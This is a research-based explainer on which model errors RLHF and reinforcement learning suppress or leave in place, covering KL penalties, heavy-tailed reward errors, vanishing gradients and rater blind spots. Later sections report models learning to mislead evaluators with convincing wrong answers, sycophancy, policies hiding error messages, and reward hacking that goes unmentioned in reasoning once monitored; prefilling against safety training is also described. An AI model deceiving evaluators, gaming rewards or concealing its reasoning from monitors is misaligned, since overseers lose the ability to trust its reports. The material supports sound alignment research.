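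Many recent recipes have no KL penalty, so the formula doesn't apply to them. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analysed an idealised version of such training and found that when two outputs earn the same above-average reward, the one that is already more likely gains faster. This would favour correct answers over false ones in the worked example, but it would favour the false answer on a prompt where that answer is the most likely.

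How steeply a penalised error falls also depends on the direction of the KL penalty. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) gives the best policy when the divergence is measured in the opposite direction to the usual one, from the reference model to the policy. Outputs with equal rewards still keep their relative odds, but the penalised error falls much less. In the worked example, the same reward penalty of 5β would leave toxicity at 1.7% instead of 0.07%.

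### When errors in the reward model defeat the KL penalty

Developers use a KL penalty partly to stop the policy from exploiting mistakes in the reward model. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this protection can fail completely if the reward model makes extreme mistakes too often.

The reward can be treated as the sum of an answer's true usefulness and an error. The penalty's effect depends on how quickly the probability of large errors falls as their size grows. It falls at least exponentially in a light-tailed distribution, such as the normal distribution, and more slowly than any exponential in a heavy-tailed one.

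Suppose one in a trillion of the reference model's answers scores a million points too high. A new policy gives such answers once in 100,000 replies and otherwise behaves as before. Its average reward rises by about 10 points. Its KL divergence from the reference model is roughly the new probability times the logarithm of the ratio of new to old probability, or 0.00001 × ln(10,000,000), which is about 0.00016. So unless β is enormous, the penalty is negligible next to the gain. A policy that chose still rarer and more extreme answers could raise its reward without limit while its KL divergence shrank towards zero.

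With light tails, this doesn't work. If the probability of an error of t points fell as exp(−t), an error of a million points would be so improbable that the same change would produce a KL divergence of about 10, roughly as large as the gain in reward.

In 99,999 of every 100,000 replies, the new policy makes the same errors as the reference model, so the toxic answers in the worked example would stay at about 10% despite their penalty. Such policies score extremely well but are no more useful than the reference model. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. The tilting formula also fails here, because Z is the average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's answers. With a heavy tail of high scores, that average is infinite, so no best policy exists.

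The proof shows that such policies exist, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think training would more likely increase both the reward and the KL divergence, which might still produce useful improvements. They also looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, but Starling's scores for 30,000 random token strings were ambiguous.

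They then searched directly for strings that Starling would overrate. Using the best string they found in 1% of replies would have produced a KL divergence of about 13 and a gain of less than 0.03 points, too little to offset any ordinary penalty. These are small models from several years ago, and the search covered only a tiny fraction of possible strings. The results suggest that catastrophic Goodhart wasn't a practical problem for these models, but they don't rule it out for others.

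Limiting the size of the reward prevents this failure. A program that awards 0 or 1 can't give a score a million points too high, though it can still pass a wrong answer. However, a limit can distort rewards that should be extreme. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, which would ignore the difference between a large loss and a ruinous one if its reward had a fixed minimum.

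Another option is to replace the KL divergence with a measure that more heavily penalises large increases in the probability of rare outputs. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that one family of such measures, the Rényi divergences, keeps the gain in reward finite when scores are heavy-tailed. In the paper's experiments, these divergences also kept the learned reward closer to the true one than KL did.

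Light-tailed reward errors don't guarantee a good result either. In earlier experiments, true quality rose and then fell as a policy optimised a learned reward. Kwa and colleagues suspect this happens because the reward model's errors are related to usefulness, whereas their favourable result for light tails assumes the two are independent. The features that earn an answer an undeserved high score may also make it worse.

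The amount of preference data therefore limits how far it is worth moving from the reference model. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) found that the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly with the square root of the allowed KL divergence or of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. This rule closely fitted the results of their tests, which used a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of human raters. Where data is the limit, going from a thousand comparisons to a million would raise the achievable gain by only about 40%. Lowering β further without more data would still reduce whatever the reward model penalizes, but it would no longer be likely to improve the answers.

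## Which errors does the training signal reach?

The tilting formula describes the policy that training would produce if it reached the optimum. Real training moves towards that policy in small updates, and each update depends on a few answers the model has just generated. If those answers all earn the same reward, even a large penalty may have almost no effect.

### What one update does

PPO and GRPO are both policy-gradient methods. They calculate how to change the network's parameters to make each answer more probable, then weight these changes by how far each reward is above or below the average:

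gradient = average of [(reward − average reward) × ∇ log π(answer)]

Here π(answer) is the policy's probability for the answer, and ∇ log π(answer) is the direction of parameter change that raises it fastest. If all the answers earn the same reward, every weight is zero, so the reward doesn't change the parameters, whether the answers are all excellent or all wrong.

Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved that the gradient is also small when the rewards are nearly equal. For any single prompt,

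size of gradient ≤ 6 × L × γ × (standard deviation of reward)^(2/3)

where L is the length of the answer in tokens and γ measures how strongly the network's outputs respond to a change in its parameters. The standard deviation is taken over all the answers the model might give to that prompt. The average reward doesn't appear in the formula, so a prompt on which the model does badly every time produces as little gradient as one on which it does well every time. A similar bound holds for PPO.

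SFT doesn't have this problem. The correct answer comes from outside the model, and the gradient is usually large when the model gives that answer a low probability.

Razin and colleagues studied two small early models, GPT-2 and T5-base, on GRUE, a benchmark of seven text-generation datasets. Three of the datasets had many prompts for which the rewards were poor and nearly constant across a model's answers. In one of them, NarrativeQA, the task is to answer questions about a passage, but the pretrained model often continued the passage instead, so nearly all its answers got about the same low score. Reinforcement learning changed the rewards on such prompts much less than on others, while supervised fine-tuning changed rewards more evenly across prompts.

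To test whether the model had generated too few answers to find a good one, Razin and colleagues trained small classifiers with so few possible outputs that they could calculate the gradient exactly. Reinforcement learning still made very little progress on the examples with nearly constant rewards, while SFT learned them quickly. In a simplified linear model, they proved that the time reinforcement learning needs grows at least as fast as 1/(standard deviation)² of the reward, whereas SFT's grows only with the logarithm of 1/(standard deviation). If the standard deviation falls from 0.1 to 0.01, 1/(standard deviation)² rises a hundredfold and the logarithm doubles.

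On NarrativeQA, reinforcement learning alone reached an average training reward of 0.10, compared with 0.54 when SFT came first. SFT with 1% of the labelled examples and 40% of the usual steps was enough to reach 96% of the reward possible with a full SFT phase. Raising the learning rate or making the model's outputs more random did not help.

These models are far weaker than current ones, which rarely ignore a task altogether. But they still often ignored the task after training, even though this error was penalised. The claim that penalised errors fall steeply therefore holds only if the model already avoids the error some of the time.

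### Invisible, constant and rare errors

Training can leave an error in place because the reward doesn't register it, the model always makes it, or the model hardly ever makes it. Only the first kind of error is unpenalised in the sense used so far. The other two lower the reward whenever they occur, but training rarely compares answers that have the error with answers that don't.

Suppose an error occurs with probability ε and lowers the reward by Δ, and all other answers earn the same reward. The standard deviation is then

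Δ × √(ε(1 − ε))

This is zero if Δ is zero, and close to zero if ε is near 0 or 1. The table also gives the push against the error, which is how fast the average reward rises as the error's log-odds fall. In this simple case, the push equals Δε(1 − ε).

| Frequency of the error (ε) | Standard deviation of reward | Push against the error | Chance that 16 answers include it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5Δ | 0.25Δ | over 99.99% |
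| 0.01 | 0.0995Δ | 0.0099Δ | 15% |
| 0.001 | 0.032Δ | 0.001Δ | 1.6% |
| 0.0001 | 0.01Δ | 0.0001Δ | 0.16% |

As an error becomes rarer, the push falls much faster than the standard deviation. If an error goes from occurring in half of answers to occurring in one in 10,000, the standard deviation shrinks by a factor of 50 and the push by a factor of 2,500. The theorem gives only an upper limit on the gradient, so the actual gradient can be far smaller.

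The last column matters for GRPO, which compares answers within a group. The chance that a group of 16 contains a 1-in-1,000 failure is 1 − 0.999^16, or about 1.6%, so it would take about 63 groups, on average, to sample the failure once. The other 98.4% of groups contain no information about the failure. When one answer in 16 does fail, GRPO penalizes it strongly, because dividing by the group's small standard deviation gives the failure an advantage of about −3.9 and each of the other answers about +0.26.

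This slows progress against errors that are already rare. If training follows the push in the table exactly, each tenfold reduction takes about ten times as long as the one before, but at the optimum each requires only another 2.3β of penalty. A policy with one toxic answer in a million may therefore be optimal under a fairly modest penalty and still take far too long to reach.

Real training can do better than this because the network's shared parameters may carry an improvement on one prompt over to others, and because developers can look for prompts on which a rare failure is common. OpenAI's automated attacker does this for hidden instructions. A failure that occurs once in 10,000 ordinary conversations might occur in 30% of replies to a well-chosen attack, which would raise the standard deviation from 0.01Δ to 0.46Δ.

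Errors that the model always makes are a more serious problem. The standard deviation of the reward is the same at a 99.99% error rate as at 0.01%, but at 99.99% nearly every answer is wrong. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) explains that when GRPO uses rewards of 1 or 0 and every answer in a group fails, the mean reward is 0, every advantage is 0, and the reward contributes nothing to the update. The hardest problems in the training set are therefore the most likely to have no effect.

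The standard deviation of the reward may be large even when the reward doesn't register a particular error. In the earlier example, the model solves a mathematics problem about half the time and invents a remark about the theorem's history. The effect of training on the remark depends on whether the remark and the reward vary together. If the remark is equally common in right and wrong answers, training on average makes it neither more nor less common. If it is more common in right answers, training makes it more common still, even though no one meant to reward it.

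### Which tokens the signal reaches

The same reasoning applies within a single answer. Qi and colleagues found in 2025 that safety training changes a model's probabilities mostly over the first few tokens of a reply and leaves those for later tokens close to the base model's. *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?* (Young, 2026) offers a mathematical explanation.

Young assumes that each complete reply has a harm score between 0 and 1. After t tokens, let h_t be the average harm of all the ways the model might finish the reply. The gradient of expected harm is then a sum of one term for each position:

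term for position t = average over openings of Cov(h_t, ∇ log π(token t | earlier tokens))

The covariance measures whether raising a token's probability tends to go with higher or lower expected harm. If the expected harm at a position is the same whichever token comes next, the covariance is zero and the position adds nothing to the gradient.

Suppose a model receives a harmful request and is equally likely to begin with a refusal or with "Sure". The chance of a harmful reply is 2% after a refusal and 98% after "Sure". Before the first token, the variance in harm is 0.25. The choice of opening accounts for 0.48², or about 0.23, which is 92% of that variance. The remaining tokens together account for the other 8%. Young proves that a position's contribution to the gradient is at most proportional to the square root of the variance it accounts for, so later tokens get a weak signal.

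If the opening of a response fully determined whether it was harmful, later tokens would get no training signal. Young calls the point where this happens the harm horizon, and concludes that standard training can't make a model safe beyond it, however well the optimisation works.

The proof requires the early tokens to fix the harm score exactly, which may be uncommon in practice. A model that starts to comply can still refuse later in the reply, and a reward model may give a lower score to a reply with more dangerous detail. In either case, later tokens affect the score and get some training signal. The analysis also treats the harm score as known, considers one prompt and one reply at a time, and works with the average gradient. In an actual GRPO update, every token in a good answer gets the same positive advantage, including tokens that made no difference. The updates to those tokens cancel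 out over many samples, but with few samples they can cause random drift.

Young's simplest results about where training ends up also assume that each position has its own parameters. In a real network all positions share parameters, so training the first few tokens can change the later ones too. Young proves that these side effects are unrelated to harm beyond the horizon, but this follows almost directly from the definition, since nothing written after the horizon can affect the harm score. Young predicts that shared parameters don't make a model more likely to recover from a bad opening, but this is an empirical question, and Young suggests measuring it.

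The analysis helps explain why prefilling, in which someone other than the model writes the beginning of its reply, can weaken safety training. A trained model seldom produces a harmful opening itself, so training rarely includes one. If the model always continued harmfully from such an opening, the continuations would also earn equal rewards. Training would then have little effect on the error, because the error would be rare among all replies but constant among those with such an opening.

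A possible remedy is to include bad openings in training and penalise the model for failing to recover from them. Young finds that, beyond the harm horizon, the best policy under such a penalty adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of recovering. If the base model would recover 1% of the time, adding 5 to the log-odds would raise this to 60%. A base model that almost never recovered would need a much larger penalty to reach the same rate.

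### Can reinforcement learning fix an error the model always makes?

If a model never solves a problem, reinforcement learning has no success to reinforce. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, a 2026 survey, cites a proof by Davis and Recht that a family of such algorithms makes no progress if the base model can't generate any correct answers. But a language model gives every answer at least a tiny probability, so the practical question is whether training can find extremely rare successes or create them indirectly.

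Researchers test this by drawing many answers to each problem. The score pass@k is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. A model with a 0.1% chance of solving a problem in one attempt has a 64% chance of solving it at least once in 1,024 attempts. If training only makes existing successes more frequent, the trained model should score higher at k = 1, but its lead should disappear as k grows.

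Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, with the base models overtaking the trained ones. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems than its trained version at k = 128. During one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

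Lucky guesses could inflate a base model's score when it has hundreds of attempts. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems the models had solved. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, the base model produced at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of the 25 problems they checked. Guessing is also very unlikely to explain the programming results, since a program has to pass a series of tests.

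The trained models also had more problems that they never solved. This suggests that training can turn occasional success on some problems into constant failure. Further training on those problems would then have no correct answers to reinforce.

The strongest evidence on the other side came from the 2025 paper *ProRL*, in which Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for much longer than usual. They reported that the trained model succeeded every time on some tasks where the starting model always failed, however many answers they sampled. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, a 2026 survey, reports that the gains lasted on some difficult programming tasks and unfamiliar problems but levelled off on others.

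*The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025), which shares four authors with ProRL, then compared the ProRL models with their starting model question by question, drawing thousands of answers to most questions. Of about 3,400 questions, the second ProRL model solved 48 that the starting model never solved, but failed on 175 that the starting model solved. On a hard graph-colouring task, ProRL's success rate on one attempt was 96%, against 12% for the starting model, but with 2,048 attempts per question, both solved every question. On three other tasks, ProRL kept its lead even at the largest number of attempts.

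These counts are somewhat noisy, because a question that a model solves once in several thousand attempts may count as solved in one test and unsolved in another. ProRL's starting model had also learned from a stronger model's reasoning, so it wasn't a purely pretrained baseline. Still, the results suggest that both sides were partly right. Most of the improvement came from making existing successes more reliable, but some problems became solvable in practice.

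### What newer experiments settle

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a trained model's advantage comes from a few token choices. They compared Qwen3-4B-Base, a small pretrained model, with a version of it trained with GRPO. On 120 problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics contest, training raised the share of correct answers from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then let the base model write the solutions but used the trained model's token wherever the two models' top choices differed. These substitutions, at about 4% of positions, recovered 90.5% of the gain.

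Making the base model start with the word "Alright", as the trained model usually did, recovered 35%. With 256 attempts per problem, the combined system solved 67.5% of problems and the trained model solved 61.4%. The base model could evidently write most of each solution but went wrong at a few important points. But each borrowed token affects everything after it, so 4% of the tokens could account for much more than 4% of the reasoning.

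Training can also make a long task solvable by making the model more accurate at each step. If a task has five steps and the model gets each right 30% of the time, it completes the task with probability 0.3^5, or 0.24%. At 70% per step, the probability is 16.8%. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, tested this with invented systems of algebra. They trained models only on single operations and tested them on chains of two to five. Of the tasks that a base model had failed in all 128 attempts, the trained model could solve 22.6% at least one time in eight.

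Wang and colleagues call this a new capability, but some of these tasks may only have looked impossible, because a model with a 0.24% chance of success per attempt would fail 128 times in a row about 73% of the time. The disagreement is partly about what counts as an ability. Training also made the Llama and Gemma models less reliable at some operations they had already mastered.

Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, ran the most direct test of whether training needs some initial success. The task was to transform a five-digit string in two to four steps, each of which either moved the first digit to the end or added 3 to the first digit. Qu taught three small models each operation separately until they performed both almost perfectly, then showed some copies of the models a few examples of the operations combined. All copies then had the same GRPO training, which rewarded only fully correct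 sequences. The table gives success on one attempt before and after GRPO training.

| Combined examples shown first | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% → 0% | 0% → 48% | 0% → 0% |
| 100 | 6% → 45% | 55% → 98% | 5% → 31% |
| 300 | 75% → 99% | 96% → 99% | 19% → 87% |

Without combined examples, two of the models learned nothing, even though they could perform each operation. Gemma did learn, but Qu found that before training it had already solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts each, and those rare successes were apparently enough to start from. These results are strong evidence for the condition suggested by the work on vanishing gradients, though they come from small models and an artificial task. Gemma's result also means that a test with no successes can't prove that training will fail.

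*Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) reports a more encouraging result, that teaching skills separately prepared a model for reinforcement learning better than examples of the combined task did. Qu's results suggest that teaching skills separately helps only if the model sometimes combines them on its own.

Developers can create those first successes in several ways. Cai and colleagues had a stronger model write solutions to a small number of problems at or just beyond the limit of what the model being trained could solve. They used the solutions for brief SFT and then applied GRPO, repeating the cycle three times. Across five models, pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points, whereas it fell by 0.5 points with ordinary RLVR. Some of that gain comes from the stronger model's knowledge, so it doesn't show what reinforcement learning could find alone.

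Other methods need no teacher. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025), a model that earned no reward on a hard search task began to solve it after easier versions were added to the training set. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) describes programming tasks that a model never solved completely. Partial credit for each test passed gave the model something to learn from, although its rate of complete solutions stayed below 1%. After training switched to rewarding only complete solutions, the model suddenly learned to solve the tasks.

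Missing facts are harder to fix this way. A model that doesn't know a person's birthday will guess it correctly about once in 365 attempts, so a group of 16 answers has roughly a 4% chance of including the right date. Enough training on that one question could teach the model the date, but not anyone else's birthday. Training can more easily change whether the model guesses, provided the model sometimes says "I don't know" and the reward favours that over a wrong date.

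## Which errors can raters and reward models see?

The penalty RLHF puts on an error, Δ in the earlier formulas, depends on how often raters catch the error and how well the reward model learns from their choices.

### From detection to penalty

The Bradley–Terry formula turns a gap in reward into a probability of being chosen, and it also works in reverse. Suppose two answers differ only in that one contains an error, and raters choose the error-free one with probability p. The reward gap that best fits their choices is

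Δ = ln(p / (1 − p))

If raters choose the error-free answer 95% of the time, the gap is 2.94. At 57% it is only 0.28. Under the best policy with a KL penalty, the error's odds are multiplied by exp(−Δ/β), which now becomes

((1 − p) / p)^(1/β)

With β at 0.5, the error's odds are multiplied by about 0.003 in the first case, which nearly eliminates it, and by about 0.57 in the second. Raters favoured the error-free answer in both cases.

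Suppose raters who catch the error always reject the answer, and raters who miss it choose between the two answers with equal probability. If a fraction d of raters catch the error, p is (1 + d)/2. The table applies this formula to an error that the reference model makes in 20% of its answers, again with β at 0.5.

| Raters who catch the error | Choices for the error-free answer | Reward gap | Factor on the error's odds | Error rate at the optimum |
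|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 0 | 1 | 20% |
| 14% | 57% | 0.28 | 0.57 | 12.5% |
| 50% | 75% | 1.10 | 0.11 | 2.7% |
| 90% | 95% | 2.94 | 0.003 | 0.07% |
| 99% | 99.5% | 5.29 | 0.00003 | 0.0006% |

Raters are about six times as likely to catch the error in the 90% row as the one in the 14% row, but the first error ends up about 180 times rarer than the second. Some errors can therefore become much rarer than others just because they are easier to notice, without anyone deciding which errors matter.

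Careless rating also limits the penalty on obvious errors. If raters click at random one time in ten, they choose the error-free answer only 95% of the time even when the error is impossible to miss, so the gap can't exceed 2.94.

In real comparisons, the two answers usually differ in many ways at once. The reward model also has to generalise from a limited number of pairs, and developers often rescale its scores, so a β of 0.5 has no fixed meaning. The table is therefore a guide to the shape of the relationship and can't predict error rates in a real model.

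### What raters miss

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) measured which errors affect people's judgements. One group of crowdworkers checked 900 summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides for ten kinds of error. A separate group gave the same texts an overall score from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they liked.

Needless refusals lowered the overall score most. Factual errors and misrepresentations of information from the prompt lowered it much less. Harmful content had no measurable effect, presumably because fewer than 1% of the texts contained any. Crowdworkers also agreed far more about refusals than about facts (0.94 against 0.64, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). Checking a fact takes more work than spotting a refusal.

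The ten kinds of error did not include leaving out something important. Raters probably miss many omissions, because to notice one they have to know what should have been there. This experiment did not measure how many they miss.

In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues used hidden instructions to make models write cautiously or assertively. Crowdworkers again marked the errors, and the researchers carefully checked a subset of the answers themselves. The table shows the share of answers, excluding refusals, that each group judged to contain a factual error.

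| Style of answer | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No style requested | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers found the most factual errors in the assertive answers, where the crowdworkers found the fewest. Dividing the crowdworkers' error rates by the researchers' suggests that crowdworkers caught about 57% of the errors in cautious answers and 9% of those in assertive ones. If raters' choices followed the simple model above, with β at 0.5, false claims would keep about 7% of their odds in cautious answers and 70% in assertive ones.

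These detection rates are rough. The two groups didn't check exactly the same answers, some of the crowdworkers' flags may have been wrong, and the researchers knew what they were testing. But raters giving ordinary preference judgments may well catch even fewer errors. People in this experiment were asked to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, and raters who only have to pick the better answer have less reason to check.

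Raters' first impressions of an answer also seem to affect which errors they report. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed crowdworkers an answer that the model had written for a different prompt. The workers correctly marked it as irrelevant, but they also marked it as less factual and more self-contradictory, although neither depends on the prompt. A reward model fitted to such judgements would have trouble distinguishing kinds of error.

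### What reward models miss

A reward model can fail to learn some of what raters noticed. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2024) studied an open reward model trained on 160,800 comparisons that Anthropic had published. An earlier version, not trained on this data, agreed with people's choices on 57% of the pairs. Training raised that to 74%. On the other 26%, the trained model scored the rejected answer higher. These include the 8% of pairs on which the earlier version had agreed with people.

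Some of the human choices were probably mistaken or arbitrary, so the 26% disagreement rate isn't necessarily the reward model's error rate. Revel and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo label every answer as helpful or not and harmless or not, and in 73% of pairs the labels gave no reason to prefer either answer. In the remaining pairs, if the reward model disagreed with the human choice both before and after training, the labels usually favoured the answer the model scored higher.

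People can't have chosen at random on the full 73% of pairs, though, because a reward model that hadn't memorised the data would then have disagreed with them on at least 36% of all pairs. The reward model also had only 435 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, so the figure shouldn't be taken as typical.

Revel and colleagues also estimated how much each feature of a text changed its reward score. Before training on comparisons, the reward model scored harmless text 0.85 points lower than harmful text, other things being equal. Afterwards, it scored harmless text 2.09 points higher. With β at 0.5, a gap of that size would cut the odds of a harmful answer to about 1.5% of their previous value. The trained model scored eloquent text 0.81 points higher than plain text, which would multiply the odds of an eloquent answer over a plain one by about five. Training had reduced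 this bonus from 1.40 points, but the model still gave style a fair amount of weight.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) compared accuracy across kinds of error. In most of the benchmark, a reward model scores one good answer and three bad ones, and succeeds if the good one scores highest. Guessing would succeed 25% of the time. The table shows the accuracy of two of the best dedicated reward models and of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general model used as a judge.

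| What is wrong with the bad answers | Skywork-Reward-V2 (8B) | LMUnit (72B) | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-topic or unresponsive | 98.4% | 96.8% | 80.5% |
| Wrong response to a safety-related prompt | 96.7% | 91.3% | 88.1% |
| Factual errors | 84.6% | 87.2% | 75.5% |
| Wrong answers in maths and science | 77.6% | 72.7% | 89.8% |
| Broken instructions about form | 66.3% | 54.4% | 61.9% |

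The dedicated reward models almost always recognised off-topic and unsafe answers, but they were much less reliable on facts, mathematics and precise instructions. Their scores are lower than pairwise accuracy would be, because picking one answer from four is harder than choosing between two. A model with an independent 87% chance of ranking the good answer above each of the three bad ones would pick the good answer about 66% of the time.

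The categories differ in difficulty because of how they were built, so comparisons between them are uncertain. Malik and colleagues produced the off-topic answers by altering the prompt, so those answers were obviously wrong. For factual errors, they kept an answer only if two language models agreed on whether it was accurate. This makes the labels more reliable but probably removes many of the subtle errors that a reward model would be most likely to miss.

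Accuracy also measures only whether the reward model gives the better response a higher score, while the tilting formula depends on how much higher the score is. Malik and colleagues used PPO to train a model with each of 17 reward models. Among reward models that were related to the model being trained and had seen similar prompts, those that scored between 49.8 and 68.5 on the benchmark led to about equally good average results on nine standard tests. So a more accurate reward model need not produce a better policy on average. These averages don't show whether the policies made different kinds of mistakes.

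### Errors that raters prefer

So far, raters who miss an error have been tossing a coin. But some errors make an answer more attractive to anyone who doesn't notice them. If those raters choose the flawed answer with probability q, the error-free answer wins with probability

p = d + (1 − d)(1 − q)

When q is 70%, training penalises the error only if raters catch it more than 29% of the time, and rewards it if they catch it less often. If they catch it only 14% of the time and β is 0.5, the error's odds rise by a factor of about 2.3, so an error that appeared in 20% of answers would appear in 36%.

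Assertiveness is a likely example. In Hosking and colleagues' data, its correlation with overall quality scores was 0.68, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. Some of that correlation may be justified, since a confident tone is often warranted in a good answer. But Llama 2, which Meta trained with RLHF, was more assertive than the other models at any given level of rated quality. Hosking and colleagues call this preliminary evidence because the models differed in many other ways.

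The same raters also preferred longer answers, until the text began to repeat itself. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) mentions an earlier experiment by Singhal and colleagues in which a model trained against a reward model built from Stack Exchange votes learned to write long answers of lower quality. A preference for length isn't always a mistake, because a longer answer may leave out less, but training can also raise the score by adding useless words.

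A positive tone can also mislead a reward model. When Revel and colleagues had a language model reword a sample of the answers without changing their meaning, the reward model's agreement with people fell from 74% to 71%. Changes in how positive the text sounded explained a significant part of the drop.

Sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear, is the best-known error of this kind. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma and colleagues (2023) found that raters were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's stated views. Both people and reward models sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one. A rater can easily notice and enjoy agreement but may need to do some research to refute the false claim it supports.

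The problem appeared in a public product in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become excessively flattering. OpenAI said that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had probably weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Users who clicked thumbs-up were judging one reply that had just pleased them, and few would have known whether it was good advice. The update had done well in OpenAI's standard tests and in a trial with a small group of users, although some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off.

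### When training makes errors harder to catch

Detection rates can also change during training. Suppose 20% of a reference model's answers are false. Half of these are clumsy, and raters would catch 90% of them. The other half are plausible, and raters would catch only 14%. With β at 0.5, the best policy gives false answers only 6.7% of the time, and nearly all of them are plausible. The share of false answers that raters catch therefore falls from 52% to 14%. The model gives fewer false answers, but users are much less likely to notice the ones that remain.

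Wen and colleagues tested whether something like this happens with real people, and their result was worse than in the example. One task was to choose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argue for the choice. The other was to write programs for hard algorithmic problems. Both tasks have known right answers, so the researchers could measure correctness separately from people's approval.

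They trained models of about 7 billion parameters with PPO. For the reading task, they tried two reward models, one fitted to people's judgements of similar arguments and one fitted to general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. For programming, they had too few human ratings to train a reward model. In a pilot study, people had judged programs by writing two or three simple tests, so they set the reward to 1 if a program passed the two simplest tests in the benchmark and 0 otherwise.

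The evaluators were 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience. The readers had three minutes per question, while the students had ten minutes per program and could run it. The evaluators did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after its training.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | Wrong answers accepted after RLHF |
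|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Evaluators approved of more answers after training, but the answers were hardly more often correct. The last two columns cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a shift towards harder questions can't explain the rise in approval. Evaluators misjudged 58.5% of all answers from the model trained with the task-specific reward model, a higher error rate than random guessing would give.

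After training, the model's wrong answers were more convincing. The original model sometimes invented irrelevant evidence, and its arguments might begin by defending one answer and end by defending the other. The trained model's arguments were more consistent, and its invented evidence, including statistics, was more believable. Its wrong programs were harder to read and tended to pass all the tests that evaluators wrote. In one example, the trained model's program passed 27% of the benchmark's tests and the original model's passed 58%, but evaluators found the fault in the original model's program more easily.

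Training therefore reduced the signs that people use to spot errors but left the errors in place. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so inattention doesn't explain the result. Most of them did worse after the model was trained, so a few gullible people don't explain it either.

Three minutes is very little time to read a 5,000-token passage, and people given more time would surely catch more errors. The researchers also chose a fixed, weak test as the programming reward, though it matched human judgements almost as well as those judgements matched each other. The models are small and date from 2023, so the percentages may not apply to current models. But the reading experiments used ordinary reward models and training methods, and nobody designed the rewards to encourage deception.

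*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang and colleagues, 2024) gives a theoretical reason to expect this. In its model, raters see only part of what a system does and choose according to what they believe happened. The reward therefore measures how good the behaviour appears, and two outcomes that look the same to the rater earn the same reward. Lang and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, the resulting policy must make its performance look better than it is, waste effort on making a good impression, or do both. For example, if raters read only the log, an agent could earn more reward by hiding an error message than by leaving it visible.

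*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a similar failure at Google, in a small training run that did not contribute to any released model. Google accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means getting a good score without doing the task as intended. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details, and Cheng (2026) quotes its main figures in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

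Over the course of training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions that go with hacking became 26% more common. Someone monitoring the reasoning for those terms might have concluded that the problem was mostly solved. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, unmentioned ones became about four times as common.

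Google compared this with a similar run that hid the reasoning from the process that set the reward, and in that run mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty made the model mention hacking less. It's weaker evidence that the penalty caused the additional shortcuts, because the figures quoted for the comparison run cover only the mentions, and a model may learn to take more shortcuts during training anyway. The penalized model still mentioned most of its shortcuts at the end, so monitoring had become less reliable but was still useful.

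### Can better checking close the gap?

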